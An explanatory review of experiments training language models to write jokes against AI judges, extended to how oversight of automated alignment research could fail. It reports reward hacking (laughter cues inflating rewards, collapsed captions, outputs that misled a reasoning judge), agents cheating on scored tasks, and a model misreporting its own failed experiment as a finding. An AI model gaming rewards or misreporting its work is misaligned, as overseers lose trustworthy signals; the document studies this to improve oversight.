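*Comedic Fool's Gold* (Larson, 2026) cites a small 2025 experiment in which Qwen3-8B, a small language model, wrote jokes and GPT-4.1 scored them. At first, GPT-4.1 rated only how funny each joke was, on a scale from 1 to 5. Trained with this reward, Qwen repeated classic jokes.

They then gave GPT-4.1 a longer rubric with points for originality. The reward rose, and the jokes became absurd. Qwen also learned to add "bonus jokes" at the end, which GPT-4.1 rewarded. One joke whose bonus involved a tiny alien spaceship scored 6 out of 10 for humor and 7 for originality.

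In a third version, the experimenters asked GPT-4.1 for a single humor score and told it to take originality into account. The reward rose again. One of the top jokes was about a timeshare in hell, and the experimenters began to suspect that GPT-4.1 favored jokes about people scammed by the devil. They restarted training from an earlier version of the writer. The joke that eventually won begins with a cat and a laser pointer and moves on to wizardry, a portal to a "Realm of Snacks" and mice that form a union.

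The experimenters didn't find the winning jokes funny, and nobody tested them on a wider audience. A reader asked another language model, Claude 3.7, to rate the last one and got a 6 out of 10. When the reader added that some of the jokes would be bad and asked for complete honesty, the score fell to 3. Someone else who tried to repeat this still got a 7. Developers of a reward have to choose one such prompt, and training will then reinforce whatever that prompt overrates.

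Another developer trained OpenAI's o4-mini to write jokes on set topics. The reward multiplied a humor score by a relevance score, and the jokes came out as lists of topical terms. One about machine ethics frameworks names six of them before the narrator's toaster joins a union. Multiplying the scores can favor such lists over funnier jokes. If both scores go up to 10, a joke with 5 for humor and 10 for relevance earns 50, while one with 8 for humor and 6 for relevance earns 48. But the reward had risen only slightly and the run wasn't finished, so o4-mini may have written such lists before the training as well.

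### Predicted laughter as a reward

Larson wanted a chatbot to be good-humored in ordinary conversation. In the training environment, the language model Qwen3-30B-A3B talks with a partner model about office tasks, such as sorting a supply closet. The partner sometimes jokes, teases or complains. Qwen's instructions don't mention humor, so any joke it makes has to arise from the conversation.

Larson's first idea was to reward replies that are surprising but make sense, which is close to the incongruity-resolution theory of humor. A program predicted an ordinary reply and a reply with a twist, then compared the meaning of Qwen's reply with both. The reply passed if it was far from the ordinary prediction and closer to the one with the twist. The test passed 12 of 50 witty replies and 13 of 50 replies with their words shuffled.

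A separate fluency score perfectly distinguished the shuffled replies from real ones. But when Larson combined the two tests, the result also rejected some witty replies and failed further checks. Larson used neither version for training.

The reward that Larson did use came from an audience model, GLM-4.5-Air, which continues the conversation as the other participant. The more likely its next message is to begin with laughter, the higher the reward. This avoids asking a model to rate a joke, but its weakness is that people often answer laughter with laughter. Adding "Haha!" to a reply raised the natural logarithm of the predicted probability by 6.36 on average, which multiplies the probability by about 580. A laughing emoji multiplied it by more than 300, and "Nice!" more than tripled it. Laughter from the other participant also raised the reward for Qwen's next reply, whatever that reply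 said.

Larson's repair deletes both speakers' laughter from the copy of the conversation that the audience model receives. For eight cues on the deletion list, including "lol" and "hahaha", the score advantage fell from 5.3–7.5 nats to almost nothing. Three emoji and the emoticon "xD" were not on the list and still raised the score by 4.4 to 5.6 nats, multiplying the predicted probability by at least 80.

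Larson inserted all of these cues by hand, so the tests show that the reward could be exploited, not that Qwen had learned to exploit it. The four missed cues were very rare in about 150,000 of the model's replies.

### What improved in Larson's training

Larson ran three rounds of GRPO and used the repaired reward in the last one. To compare the model before and after training, Larson scored each conversation as

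C = F × (1 − S) × (1 + 0.5T) × B

F is the share of replies that stay on topic and S measures how much the model repeats itself. T, which Larson calls taste, is the predicted laughter on a scale from 0 to 1. B is 0 if any reply contains Chinese, Japanese or Korean characters or puts text between asterisks, and 1 otherwise.

Before the final run, Larson registered a target taste gain of at least 0.015. On 1,000 new conversations, average C rose by 0.0903, from 0.652 to 0.742, but taste rose by only 0.0092. Two more tests with different conversations gave taste gains of 0.0148 and 0.0086, so the model missed the target all three times.

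The training improved Qwen's formatting more clearly than its sense of humor. About two-thirds of the gain in the combined score came from a drop in the number of conversations that scored zero, from 184 to 110. The other conversations averaged about 0.80 before training, so raising 74 conversations from zero to that level adds about 0.06 to the overall average. The increase of 0.0092 in the taste score, T, adds only about 0.005 to C. Most of the zeros probably came from the rule about characters and asterisks. In one of the later tests, 2.6% of the untrained model's replies broke that rule, which is enough to give about a fifth of all ten-reply conversations a score of zero.

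A taste gain of 0.0092 corresponds to about 0.17 nats, so predicted laughter became roughly 18% more likely, from a very low starting point. In the first run, the probability that the audience model would start its next message with laughter was typically less than one in a million. No human rated any of these conversations, so the 18% is only a change in one model's predictions about another model's replies.

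Larson also tried a judge trained on *New Yorker* caption ratings. It could rank captions for cartoons it hadn't seen, but in conversations it tended to give higher scores to replies that the audience model rated lower. In a later review, Larson agreed with the audience model more often than with the caption judge. That is only one person's taste, but it suggests that a model that can judge captions may not be able to judge conversation.

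### Training a caption writer

Only one of these projects had people compare a writer's output before and after reinforcement learning. *Generating humor with information-theoretic reward signals* (Lange, 2026), a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, reports that the training didn't make *New Yorker* captions funnier.

Lange first had Qwen3-4B imitate the top-rated 10% of captions for each cartoon in the training set. GRPO then trained this writer on two rewards. One was the score from a Bradley–Terry judge that had learned from the crowd's ratings. The other was meant to capture incongruity and resolution:

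reward = a × log P(cartoon | caption) − b × log P(caption | cartoon)

The first term is high if a language model can predict from the caption what the cartoon shows, so it rewards relevance. The second rewards captions that are unlikely under the model, given the cartoon. The constants a and b set the balance between the two terms.

Lange's judge picked the better caption in 64.7% of pairs from new cartoons. Zhou and colleagues reached 82.4% with GPT-4o on data from the same contest, though the captions in their pairs were further apart in rank. Lange's judge had also learned some patterns unrelated to humor. It gave lower scores to captions that contained an @ sign, usually followed by the author's name, and deleting the name raised the score in 70.5% of cases.

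With small training steps, the writer barely changed. Between 71% and 74% of its captions were identical to the ones it had written before, and no combination of the two rewards clearly raised the judge's scores. Larger groups of captions didn't help, and neither did ignoring small differences in score. To check that the training procedure worked, Lange replaced the humor score with a trivial reward for captions above a minimum length, and that reward rose by 26%.

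With larger steps, the judge's average score rose from 0.846 to as much as 1.093, but the writer gave the same caption to all 44 test cartoons. Depending on the reward, the caption was "sorry", the word "myth" over and over, or blank space. The judge had learned only from captions that people had submitted, so its scores for this kind of text were arbitrary, and some were higher than its scores for jokes.

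For the human test, Lange chose the writer trained with small steps. Forty-six people ranked three captions for each of 20 cartoons, which gave 920 rankings:

| Caption | Ranked first | Ranked last |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a person | 66.4% | 12.6% |
| Writer before reinforcement learning | 18.9% | 41.9% |
| Writer after reinforcement learning | 14.7% | 45.4% |

People preferred the earlier writer to the later one in 51.8% of rankings. If the rankings were independent, the margin of error is about three points, so a large improvement is very unlikely. However, training barely changed the writer, so the study is good evidence that this training didn't work, but it doesn't show what training with a more accurate judge would have achieved.

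The judge preferred the trained writer's captions to human ones in about 62% of comparisons, while people preferred them in 21%. Part of the gap arose because the judge compared them with a random sample of human captions, while people saw only human captions from the top 10%. Even so, a developer who relied on the judge would have concluded that the model already wrote better captions than the contest's entrants.

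Lange repeated the experiment with news headlines in which the writer replaces one word. The judge's largest errors suggest that it missed whether the new word made sense as a joke. In a headline about Puerto Rican migration and Florida politics, it gave 2.94 out of 3 for changing "Florida" to "tree", which is only surprising. People gave that edit 0.4. In another headline, a butler brings Donald Trump a comb instead of a Coke, which makes sense to a reader who knows the jokes about Trump's hair. People gave that edit 2.6, and the judge gave it 0.23. Larson's surprise test failed in a similar way when it accepted shuffled words.

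### More favorable reports

*HumorGen* reports that selection worked but further training added nothing. Two models wrote 24 jokes for each of 1,200 prompts, using six comic personas such as the Cynic and the Absurdist. Llama 3.3 70B ranked the jokes, and a smaller model with seven billion parameters learned to imitate the top ten for each prompt. This is best-of-n selection followed by imitation, except that ten jokes were kept instead of one to preserve a range of styles.

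The researchers then continued training in two ways. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes a preferred joke more likely relative to a rejected one and needs no separate reward model, and a version of GRPO that trains on a fixed collection of jokes without generating new ones. On 400 new prompts, with Llama as the judge, the imitation model scored 1128, the DPO model 1124 and the GRPO model 1071. The imitation and DPO models placed third and fourth of 15 models, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 1059.

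*HumorGen* concludes that good training data matters more than the training method. That may be true, but both later methods reused the first stage's 24 jokes per prompt and their rankings, so they may have had little new information to use. Since Llama both chose the training jokes and judged the results, the ranking mainly shows that a small model can learn to write jokes that Llama rates highly. The second judge, Qwen 2.5 72B, isn't fully independent either, because it comes from the same family as one of the two models that wrote the training jokes. The human test had only five pairs for each of 12 comparisons, which is too few to tell whether any stage of training helped.

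When the *HumorGen* researchers trained the imitation model on 998 jokes by a stand-up comedian, its rating fell from 1084 to 653. The paper's explanation is that stand-up jokes are written for live delivery and don't work as well on the page. Llama may also be biased against the style of human comedians, and without human ratings we can't tell which explanation is right.

A team in the MWAHAHA competition used GRPO to train its joke-writing model against its own joke-rating model and described the results as reliably funny. When people voted on the competition's entries, no trained system clearly beat the simple baseline. But the votes compared finished systems built on different models, so they don't show how much training improved any one of them.

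Zhang and colleagues compared several methods on cartoon captions. According to Larson's summary, reinforcement learning had a lower overall win rate than best-of-n selection, and DPO did better than an untrained model when each system's best caption counted. The ranking of methods is plausible, since best-of-n selection can't produce the kind of collapse that Lange saw, but the judges in these comparisons were GPT-4 models, which are only moderately good at picking the crowd's favorite.

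### Judges that reason before they score

A more capable judge might be harder to exploit. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested this on general chatbot requests, not specifically humor. They treated the scores of one strong model, gpt-oss-120b, as the truth. They trained smaller models to predict those scores, then used these smaller models as judges to train three other models with GRPO. Throughout that training, they could compare the score being optimized with the gpt-oss-120b score it was meant to predict.

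Training against the small judges that gave a score immediately raised those judges' scores almost to the maximum of 9, while the scores from gpt-oss-120b rose at first and then fell. Larger judges allowed a higher peak and delayed the fall, but none prevented it. Giving a judge rubrics written by gpt-oss-120b didn't prevent it either, nor did a KL penalty.

Other judges had learned to reason before scoring, by imitating the reasoning of gpt-oss-120b. When the researchers trained models against these judges, the models' scores from gpt-oss-120b kept rising. One of the trained models, based on the small Llama 3.1 8B, scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares each answer with one from Gemini 2.0 Flash. Gemini 2.5 scored 85.2% and OpenAI's o3 scored 92.4%.

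These scores were almost useless. Liu and colleagues read more than 100 of the model's outputs and found that they contained text that misled the judge into approving them and didn't carry out the user's request. gpt-oss-120b still gave high scores after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn it about this pattern. The other two trained models didn't do as well on the benchmark, so the problem won't always be this severe.

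The judges' accuracy didn't predict how training against them would turn out. On a fixed set of answers, a judge with rubrics agreed with gpt-oss-120b slightly better than a reasoning judge did, with alphas of 0.897 and 0.893. Yet scores from gpt-oss-120b fell when a model was trained against the judge with rubrics and rose when one was trained against the reasoning judge. Liu and colleagues didn't test humor, but if the same is true there, the accuracy of Zhou and colleagues' judge on existing captions doesn't show that training a writer against it would be safe.

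### Removing cues and rewarding novelty

Deleting known cues takes little effort and works for those cues. In *jokegen2-1t-rl*, a developer called sdan included a rule against signaling laughter in the rubric for training a joke model, because the model would otherwise learn to append something like "lmao" to everything. Larson's tests are better evidence, since they measured the effect of each cue before and after the repair, but they also found four cues that the repair missed. A list can contain only the tricks that someone has thought of, and GRPO tries thousands of texts, so it may find others.

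Lange tried to train the judge to recognize nonsense by adding empty captions and repeated words to its training data with a score of zero. During training, the judge learned to separate this nonsense from real captions almost perfectly, but its accuracy at choosing between human captions fell from 81.4% to 62.4%. In validation, it ranked real captions above nonsense in fewer than 80% of cases, the minimum Lange had set in advance, and "sorry" still scored higher than real captions. Lange gave up on this approach before using it to train a writer.

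Rewarding originality has worked poorly. It led Qwen3-8B to produce absurd outputs, and Lange's surprise reward made captions collapse with training steps a tenth the size the humor score needed. It also reduced variety in the headline experiment, which is possible because the same word can be improbable in many different headlines. The writer's share of distinct replacement words fell from 22.6% to 20.8%, and its uses of "hair" rose from 82 to 126.

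A gate would give a score of zero to any joke that already exists or that the writer has told recently but, unlike a reward, would give no extra credit for strangeness. This would remove the incentive for absurdity, although a writer could still pass by making small changes to an old joke. None of these experiments tested such a gate. The closest example is Larson's penalty for repeating words from earlier replies. Variety hardly changed during Larson's final run, but we can't tell whether the penalty was the reason without a comparison run that left it out.

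### Several judges and early stopping

Using several judges helps if they make different mistakes, because a writer that has found a weakness in one judge will lose points with the others. But the outputs that Liu and colleagues describe also fooled GPT-4.1, which was not used in the training and compared pairs of answers instead of scoring them individually. The LLM judges in the humor studies also share weaknesses, such as overrating jokes that don't answer the prompt. No experiment here trained a writer against a panel of judges, so it is unclear how much protection a panel would give.

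A judge can also be useful if the developer uses it only to check progress, not for training. In the experiments with ordinary judges, gpt-oss-120b worked well for this. Its scores peaked and then fell, so a developer could have stopped at the peak. Lange saw a similar pattern with PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm. The humor score on held-out cartoons peaked at 1.9% above its starting value after 5% of the run, and later fell below that starting value.

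Early stopping fails when the separate judge has the same weakness as the training judge. With the reasoning judges, the scores from gpt-oss-120b kept rising, so a developer relying on them would have kept training while the outputs became useless. Larson also set limits in advance for warning signs, such as loss of variety or more laughter. The final model stayed within all of them and still missed the humor target. Such limits can therefore catch known forms of reward hacking, but they can't confirm that the model has become funnier.

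### Fresh human ratings

People have to supply that confirmation. In Lange's study, 46 volunteers were enough to contradict a judge that rated the model's captions above human ones. If people prefer the new writer's jokes 60% of the time, about 190 independent votes give an 80% chance of detecting that preference. A developer could collect that many votes several times during a training run, but smaller improvements take many more votes to confirm.

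The voters should compare the current writer with the version from before training, without knowing which is which. A comparison with human jokes mostly measures how good the original model was. The jokes should also come from all the settings users will have. In one of Lange's experiments with repeated rounds of DPO, the writer's captions looked normal at the randomness setting Lange used for evaluation. They became long-winded at a slightly higher setting and turned into a mixture of languages at a slightly lower one.

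Developers can also retrain the judge on new votes about the kinds of jokes the writer produces now. This addresses the cause of the problem more directly than the other defenses, since a judge makes mistakes mainly on text unlike anything people have rated. None of these humor experiments tried it. Until someone does, best-of-n selection with a small n is safer for a developer with a weak judge, because a writer that hasn't been trained against the judge will rarely produce the strange texts that the judge misjudges, and a person can read the winning joke before anyone else sees it.

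## How far the lessons carry over to overseeing AI work that is hard to verify

Supervising an AI research agent is in some ways like running a joke-writing competition. In both, there is no answer key, expert judges disagree, and language models often replace human judges who are too expensive. The comparison matters because AI companies want AI systems to do more of the alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. The blog post *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) calls automating this research the companies' main alignment strategy.

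### Reviewers can all be wrong

Unlike an audience judging whether a joke amused it, a panel of reviewers can be wrong about whether a safety technique will work. If 60% of a large audience prefers joke A to joke B, a majority of three randomly chosen members will pick A 65% of the time, a majority of 25 will pick it 85% of the time, and a majority of 101 will pick it 98% of the time.

Now suppose that 60% of the experts in a field prefer a proposal that will fail to one that would succeed, because the field trusts a flawed test. The arithmetic is the same, so a panel of 101 experts will choose the wrong proposal 98% of the time. Adding votes only brings the panel closer to the field's opinion, which is wrong here.

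Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) worry about shared errors of this kind in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*. They argue that automating alignment research could produce catastrophically misleading safety cases (evidence-based arguments that a system is safe), even if no AI agent is trying to sabotage the work. They say the errors would be correlated because AI agents share training data and often the same underlying model, studies share assumptions and methods, and human researchers share biases.

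A reader's comment on *Automated alignment is harder than you think* gives an example from aviation. In the 1980s and 1990s, aircraft flew into terrain while their autopilots did exactly what the specification required. Engineers kept checking whether the automation met its specification, and it took human-factors researchers from outside the field to ask whether that was the right test. The example is only an analogy, but it suggests that one reviewer from another field may be more useful than ten from the same field.

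### Cost, expertise and stakes

A joke takes seconds to read and nearly anyone can rate it, which is how the *New Yorker* contest collects almost 780,000 ratings in an average week. Research takes much longer to judge. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can judge proposals for AI safety research, which required labels from experts. Four researchers each spent about ten minutes, including discussion, on each of 135 proposals, so the labels took about 90 hours in total. In a comment on the paper, one reader doubted that ten minutes was enough for a considered opinion.

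A proposal is also much shorter than the work that research agents produce. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three cases at Arcadia Impact, where each run generated a couple of hundred proposed code changes full of jargon. Researchers who read these logs often misunderstood what had happened.

The stakes differ too. A website that publishes a bad joke loses little, so Ritchie and colleagues could sensibly recommend judging a joke program by the average quality of its jokes. Averaging seems a poor rule for safety research, where one false conclusion that a dangerous system is safe could outweigh many good papers.

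Research has one advantage over humor, because somebody can run the proposed experiment and find out whether the reviewers were right. But the result may come too late to help. Researchers also rarely carry out rejected proposals, so reviewers learn about their mistaken approvals much more often than their mistaken rejections.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) uses later publications as a partial answer key. It gives language models the literature up to 2025 and measures how closely their proposals match what the same research communities published in 2026. Across more than 90,000 proposals, the models took up a community's tasks and methods but rarely arrived at its concrete approaches. The score measures how well a model anticipates researchers' choices, much as a caption judge predicts a crowd's votes, so a model could lose points for a better idea that nobody in the field pursued.

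### Is judging easier than producing?

Most plans for supervising capable AI systems assume that judging work is easier than producing it. Checking a completed sudoku takes a minute, while solving one may take an hour. If research is similar, people can supervise an agent that does better research than they could, because they only have to recognize good work.

How hard it is to judge a joke depends on what the judge has to do. People can easily tell whether a joke amuses them, even if they couldn't write one. Predicting what will amuse others is much harder. GPT-4 ranked puns poorly in Goes and colleagues' study, yet the weaker ChatGPT 3.5 wrote satirical headlines that students rated almost as highly as *The Onion*'s. These results suggest that a model can write acceptable jokes before it can reliably pick the best ones, although the studies used different models and different kinds of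 jokes, so they don't compare the two abilities directly.

Reviewing a research proposal resembles the prediction task, since the reviewer has to forecast the result of an experiment. So the fact that people can easily tell whether they find something funny is no reason to expect them to review proposals well.

Early evidence from AI-generated research proposals points the same way. *When LLMs Propose Research Ideas* summarizes a Stanford study in which people gave an AI system's top-ranked proposals an average novelty rating of 5.62, compared with 4.86 for human proposals. When language models judged the proposals, the best model matched the average human judgment only 53.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But the human judges were only 56.1% consistent, so even an excellent judge could not have scored much higher on this test. The study's models are also old now.

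A judge doesn't have to be very accurate to be useful for selection. Even a weak one can usually pick a better-than-average joke from a batch of 16. An equally weak judge would be dangerous as the last check on a safety case, because it would let many serious flaws through.

### Critique, debate and decomposition

Researchers have proposed several ways to make judging easier. In one, called critique, a second AI system looks for flaws and shows them to the reviewer, who only has to confirm them. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a version of this when it tests how well models can help users with scientific tasks. One model writes an answer, a second searches it for inconsistencies, and a program scores the answer using guidance written by experts.

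In the caption experiments, o1-preview's explanations did little to help GPT-4o choose, perhaps because they included arguments for the bad captions too. Critique can fail in a similar way, because a critic told to find flaws can find something to say against every proposal. Critique should help most when the reviewer can check the objection. A reviewer can check whether the training data contains the test questions, but the objection that a project lacks ambition leaves the reviewer with the same judgment to make as before.

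In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge, and each tries to expose errors in the other's case. The method relies on false claims being harder to defend than true ones. Two systems that debate whether a joke is funny may have no false claim to expose, so humor research offers little evidence about whether debate works.

The discussions in *TASTE* come closer, although they were between people who had no reason to try to win. Two researchers scored the same proposals separately, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues checked how often the pair's preferences matched those of two other researchers who had not taken part. Agreement rose from 59% to 68% among judgments made with strong confidence, but fell from 53% to 49% across all judgments. Both changes are small enough to be due to chance, so the study gives no clear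 evidence that discussion alone brought researchers closer to a common view.

Decomposition divides a task into parts small enough for a person to check. Rubrics do something similar for jokes, but they lose part of what people care about. Spangher and colleagues found that this loss was larger for peer review than for upvotes on r/Jokes. Each part of a research project can also look sound while the whole answers the wrong question.

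Combining the parts is also risky because they may share blind spots. Suppose five checks each miss a serious flaw 20% of the time. If they fail independently, all five will miss it about 0.03% of the time. If half of each check's misses come from a blind spot that all five share, they will all miss it about 10% of the time. A safety case that treats the checks as independent would then understate the risk by a factor of about 300. Bowkis and colleagues make the same argument about alignment research in general, and note that the conclusion can be wrong even if every piece of evidence is right.

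### TASTE

TASTE, short for The AI Safety Taste Evaluation, is the most direct test of whether language models can judge safety research as experts do. Baig and colleagues built it in three stages:

1. Claude Opus 4.6 read 93 proposals by human researchers and worked out questions that could have prompted them. For 45 such questions, some of which people had written, it then wrote 135 new proposals.
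2. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5 and reported their confidence, before and after discussion.
3. Baig and colleagues kept pairs in which one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and had scored them at least two points apart. No proposal could appear in more than ten pairs.

This left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals. A model gets a pair right if it picks the proposal the confident researcher preferred. Other researchers' scores implied the same choice 77% of the time.

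The best of 19 models, Anthropic's Fable 5, scored 60%. That is weak evidence of ability, since the margin of error on 92 pairs is about ten points, and we would expect the best of 19 people guessing independently at random to score about 60% too. Fable 5's improvement from 48% to 60% when it was allowed to reason for longer is better evidence. The evidence that models do worse than the experts is stronger, because none of the 19 came close to the experts' 77%.

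Some of the models' errors resemble those of LLM humor judges. Reversing the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability of preferring one of them by as much as 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points, but on only 18 pairs. In the oogiri study, models made the opposite mistake and gave high scores to jokes that didn't answer the prompt.

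A perfect score on TASTE would show that a model can predict these researchers' preferences, including their mistakes. Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and used a language model to sort the causes of disagreement. The last column of this table is an inference about what could resolve each kind of disagreement.

| Cause of disagreement | Share | What could resolve it |
|---|---|---|
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% | Reading it again |
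| Both found the text confusing | 6% | A clearer proposal |
| They were unsure how far it had to answer the question | 5% | Clearer instructions |
| One didn't know about earlier work | 9% | A literature search |
| They expected different results, for example about whether a technique would generalize | 23% | An experiment |
| They valued importance, feasibility and novelty differently | 21% | Possibly nothing |
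| Other | 19% | Unclear |

Only the 21% of disagreements in which reviewers weighed a proposal's merits differently clearly resemble differences in sense of humor. At least 60% of the disagreements had causes that more care, information or evidence could in principle remove. Humor researchers have good reason to preserve disagreement, but an overseer should first find out why reviewers disagree.

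### Research that a program can score

AI agents do much better when a program scores their work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten failures that public benchmarks already measure, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). An agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained a model for about 30 minutes and used the model's benchmark scores to improve the method.

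The agents found methods that reduced all ten failures without making the models less capable. For comparison, 28 experienced researchers each spent up to eight hours developing methods for the same benchmarks. Anthropic reports that on deception the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original score and a perfect score, while the human researchers closed 20%.

These figures compare the best methods the agents found through repeated testing with what people produced in a working day, so they don't show who has better ideas per attempt. The agents do seem to have done more than game one test, because their best methods also worked on benchmarks they had not optimized for, in simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

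Anthropic reports a similar result from another project, in which nine agents working in parallel closed 97% of the gap between a baseline and a model trained on ground-truth labels. This took 800 hours of combined research time and about $18,000.

The contrast with TASTE has two possible explanations. AI models may be worse at judging ideas than at improving them by trial and error, or expert opinions may be a poor measure of which ideas are good. *TasteVal* (2026) gives some support to the second. It scores experimental designs by how the experiments turn out, and the best model it tested beat the expert baseline. But designing experiments on a given problem isn't the same as deciding which problems matter, so both explanations could be true.

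Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, compared new models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions. frmsaul makes a similar distinction for AI safety, arguing that agents can take over tasks with a score that anyone can verify, but people still have to decide which scores are worth raising.

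### Models that prefer their own work

An agent that works alone for days has to judge its own drafts. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks that staff at the research organization Epoch AI do in their jobs. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, and the models preferred their own output to better human work.

GPT-5 favored its own jokes in *HumorRank*, but that preference may have been justified, because another judge also ranked them highly. That explanation is weaker in Epoch's study if the human work really was better. But Epoch's staff set the standard, and they may have favored their own house style, as the *New Yorker*'s editors do.

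*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round of the same project, in which GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment that gave other models too little room to write their answers, so 22% of the runs returned none. GPT-6 Astra missed its own error and reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A second copy of the same model might well have made the same mistake.

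### Comparisons instead of scales

Pairwise comparison should carry over when a reviewer needs to pick one of several drafts for the same task. It is a poor fit for deciding whether any of them is safe to use, because a dangerous plan can win a comparison against a worse one, just as a bad joke can.

Baig and colleagues tested both formats with language models. Fable 5 scored 60% when it compared two proposals directly and 58% when it rated them one at a time. The difference is about two pairs, which is too small to support a strong preference for either format.

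Their results also show that a simple comparison leaves out useful information about the size of the difference. The human researchers scored proposals on a five-point scale, and others were more likely to agree with a preference when the scores differed by at least two points. Requiring such a gap raised agreement from 68% to 83% for proposals that answered the same question, although only 18 pairs remained, and from 64% to 79% on a much larger set of proposals that answered different questions. A reviewer comparing two drafts could therefore also say how much better one is and whether it is good enough.

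### Hiding the author

Blinding is easy to apply to short proposals, and researchers already use it outside humor. In *IdeaTaste*, experts compared AI proposals with papers from 2026 without knowing the source. The AI proposals trailed least in presentation and most in expected success, so a reviewer who judged them by their polish would have missed their biggest weakness. The study didn't test how much the ratings would have changed if the experts had known the source.

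Blinding doesn't work when reviewers know the work too well. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes tests in which agents tackle a question that experts have already spent months answering, and the same experts then review the result. They know that an AI wrote it, and they may prefer their own approach. But few other people understand the question as well, so blinded outsiders would remove one bias but bring less expertise.

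A safety reviewer may also need to know which agent produced the work, because the reviewer should look for cheating if that agent has cheated on earlier tasks. One group of reviewers could judge the idea without knowing its source, while another group that knows the source examines the logs. When the judge is a language model, removing the author's name may not be enough, because the model may still favor text in its own style. Using a different company's model as the judge would probably help more, though models from different companies can share biases.

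### Models of particular reviewers

A magazine that trains a judge model on its editors' choices wants the model to copy their taste. A judge model trained on one safety reviewer's choices would copy the reviewer's factual mistakes as well as their priorities. Reviewer-specific models therefore make sense for questions such as which risks deserve attention first, but not for predicting whether a method will work.

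Researchers have tested such models outside humor, mostly on matters of opinion. Orlikowski and colleagues, for example, predicted individual judgments of offensiveness and politeness better when they gave the model each rater's identity. The evidence from safety research is less encouraging. When Baig and colleagues showed models examples of the researchers' preferences, GPT-5.6 Sol improved but Opus 5 did not. The models' explanations showed that they often just checked which techniques each researcher liked.

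A developer could instead ask reviewers separately how likely the proposal is to work and how much it would matter if it did. Only the judgments of importance would need a separate model for each reviewer, since an experiment can eventually show whether the proposal works. Another improvement, which Baig and colleagues suggest, is to have researchers judge only proposals in their narrow areas of expertise.

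### Program checks before judgment

This practice probably carries over best of the five. A program can confirm that an experiment finished, that the reported figures match the data and that no test questions appear in the training set. Counting the empty answers would have flagged the problem in GPT-6 Astra's experiment before anyone read its conclusions. Such checks also save expert time, which is far scarcer in research than in humor.

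The study by Chen and colleagues is strong evidence that agents can make progress when programs score the results, but it tested programs as the main judge, not as a first filter before human review. The cases at Arcadia Impact show why human review still matters. Models told to raise a score sometimes cheated brazenly, and it was hard to predict when. The scores also often failed to measure what mattered to the alignment question. An expert should therefore read any proposal that passes a check before anyone approves it.

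### Fresh human panels during training

In 2022, Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic tested this practice on a chatbot. They updated both the chatbot and its reward model about once a week with new human comparisons, and reported that this improved the chatbot. Their raters could judge most answers after a short conversation, but most research can't be judged that quickly.

The amount of expert time required is a serious obstacle. At the pace of the *TASTE* researchers, comparing two proposals takes about 20 minutes, so the 190 or so votes needed to detect a 60% preference would take more than 60 hours. Full research reports would take far longer. Developers would have to run such checks only occasionally, or reserve them for outputs on which automatic judges disagree.

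New reviewers would catch a model that had learned to exploit a flaw in the automatic judge, as Lange's volunteers did with captions, but not one that had learned to exploit a belief everyone in the field shares. Training the model to win their votes could make this worse by rewarding proposals that appeal to that belief. To find such errors, developers would have to carry out a random sample of the proposals, including some the panel rejected, and compare the results with the panel's predictions.
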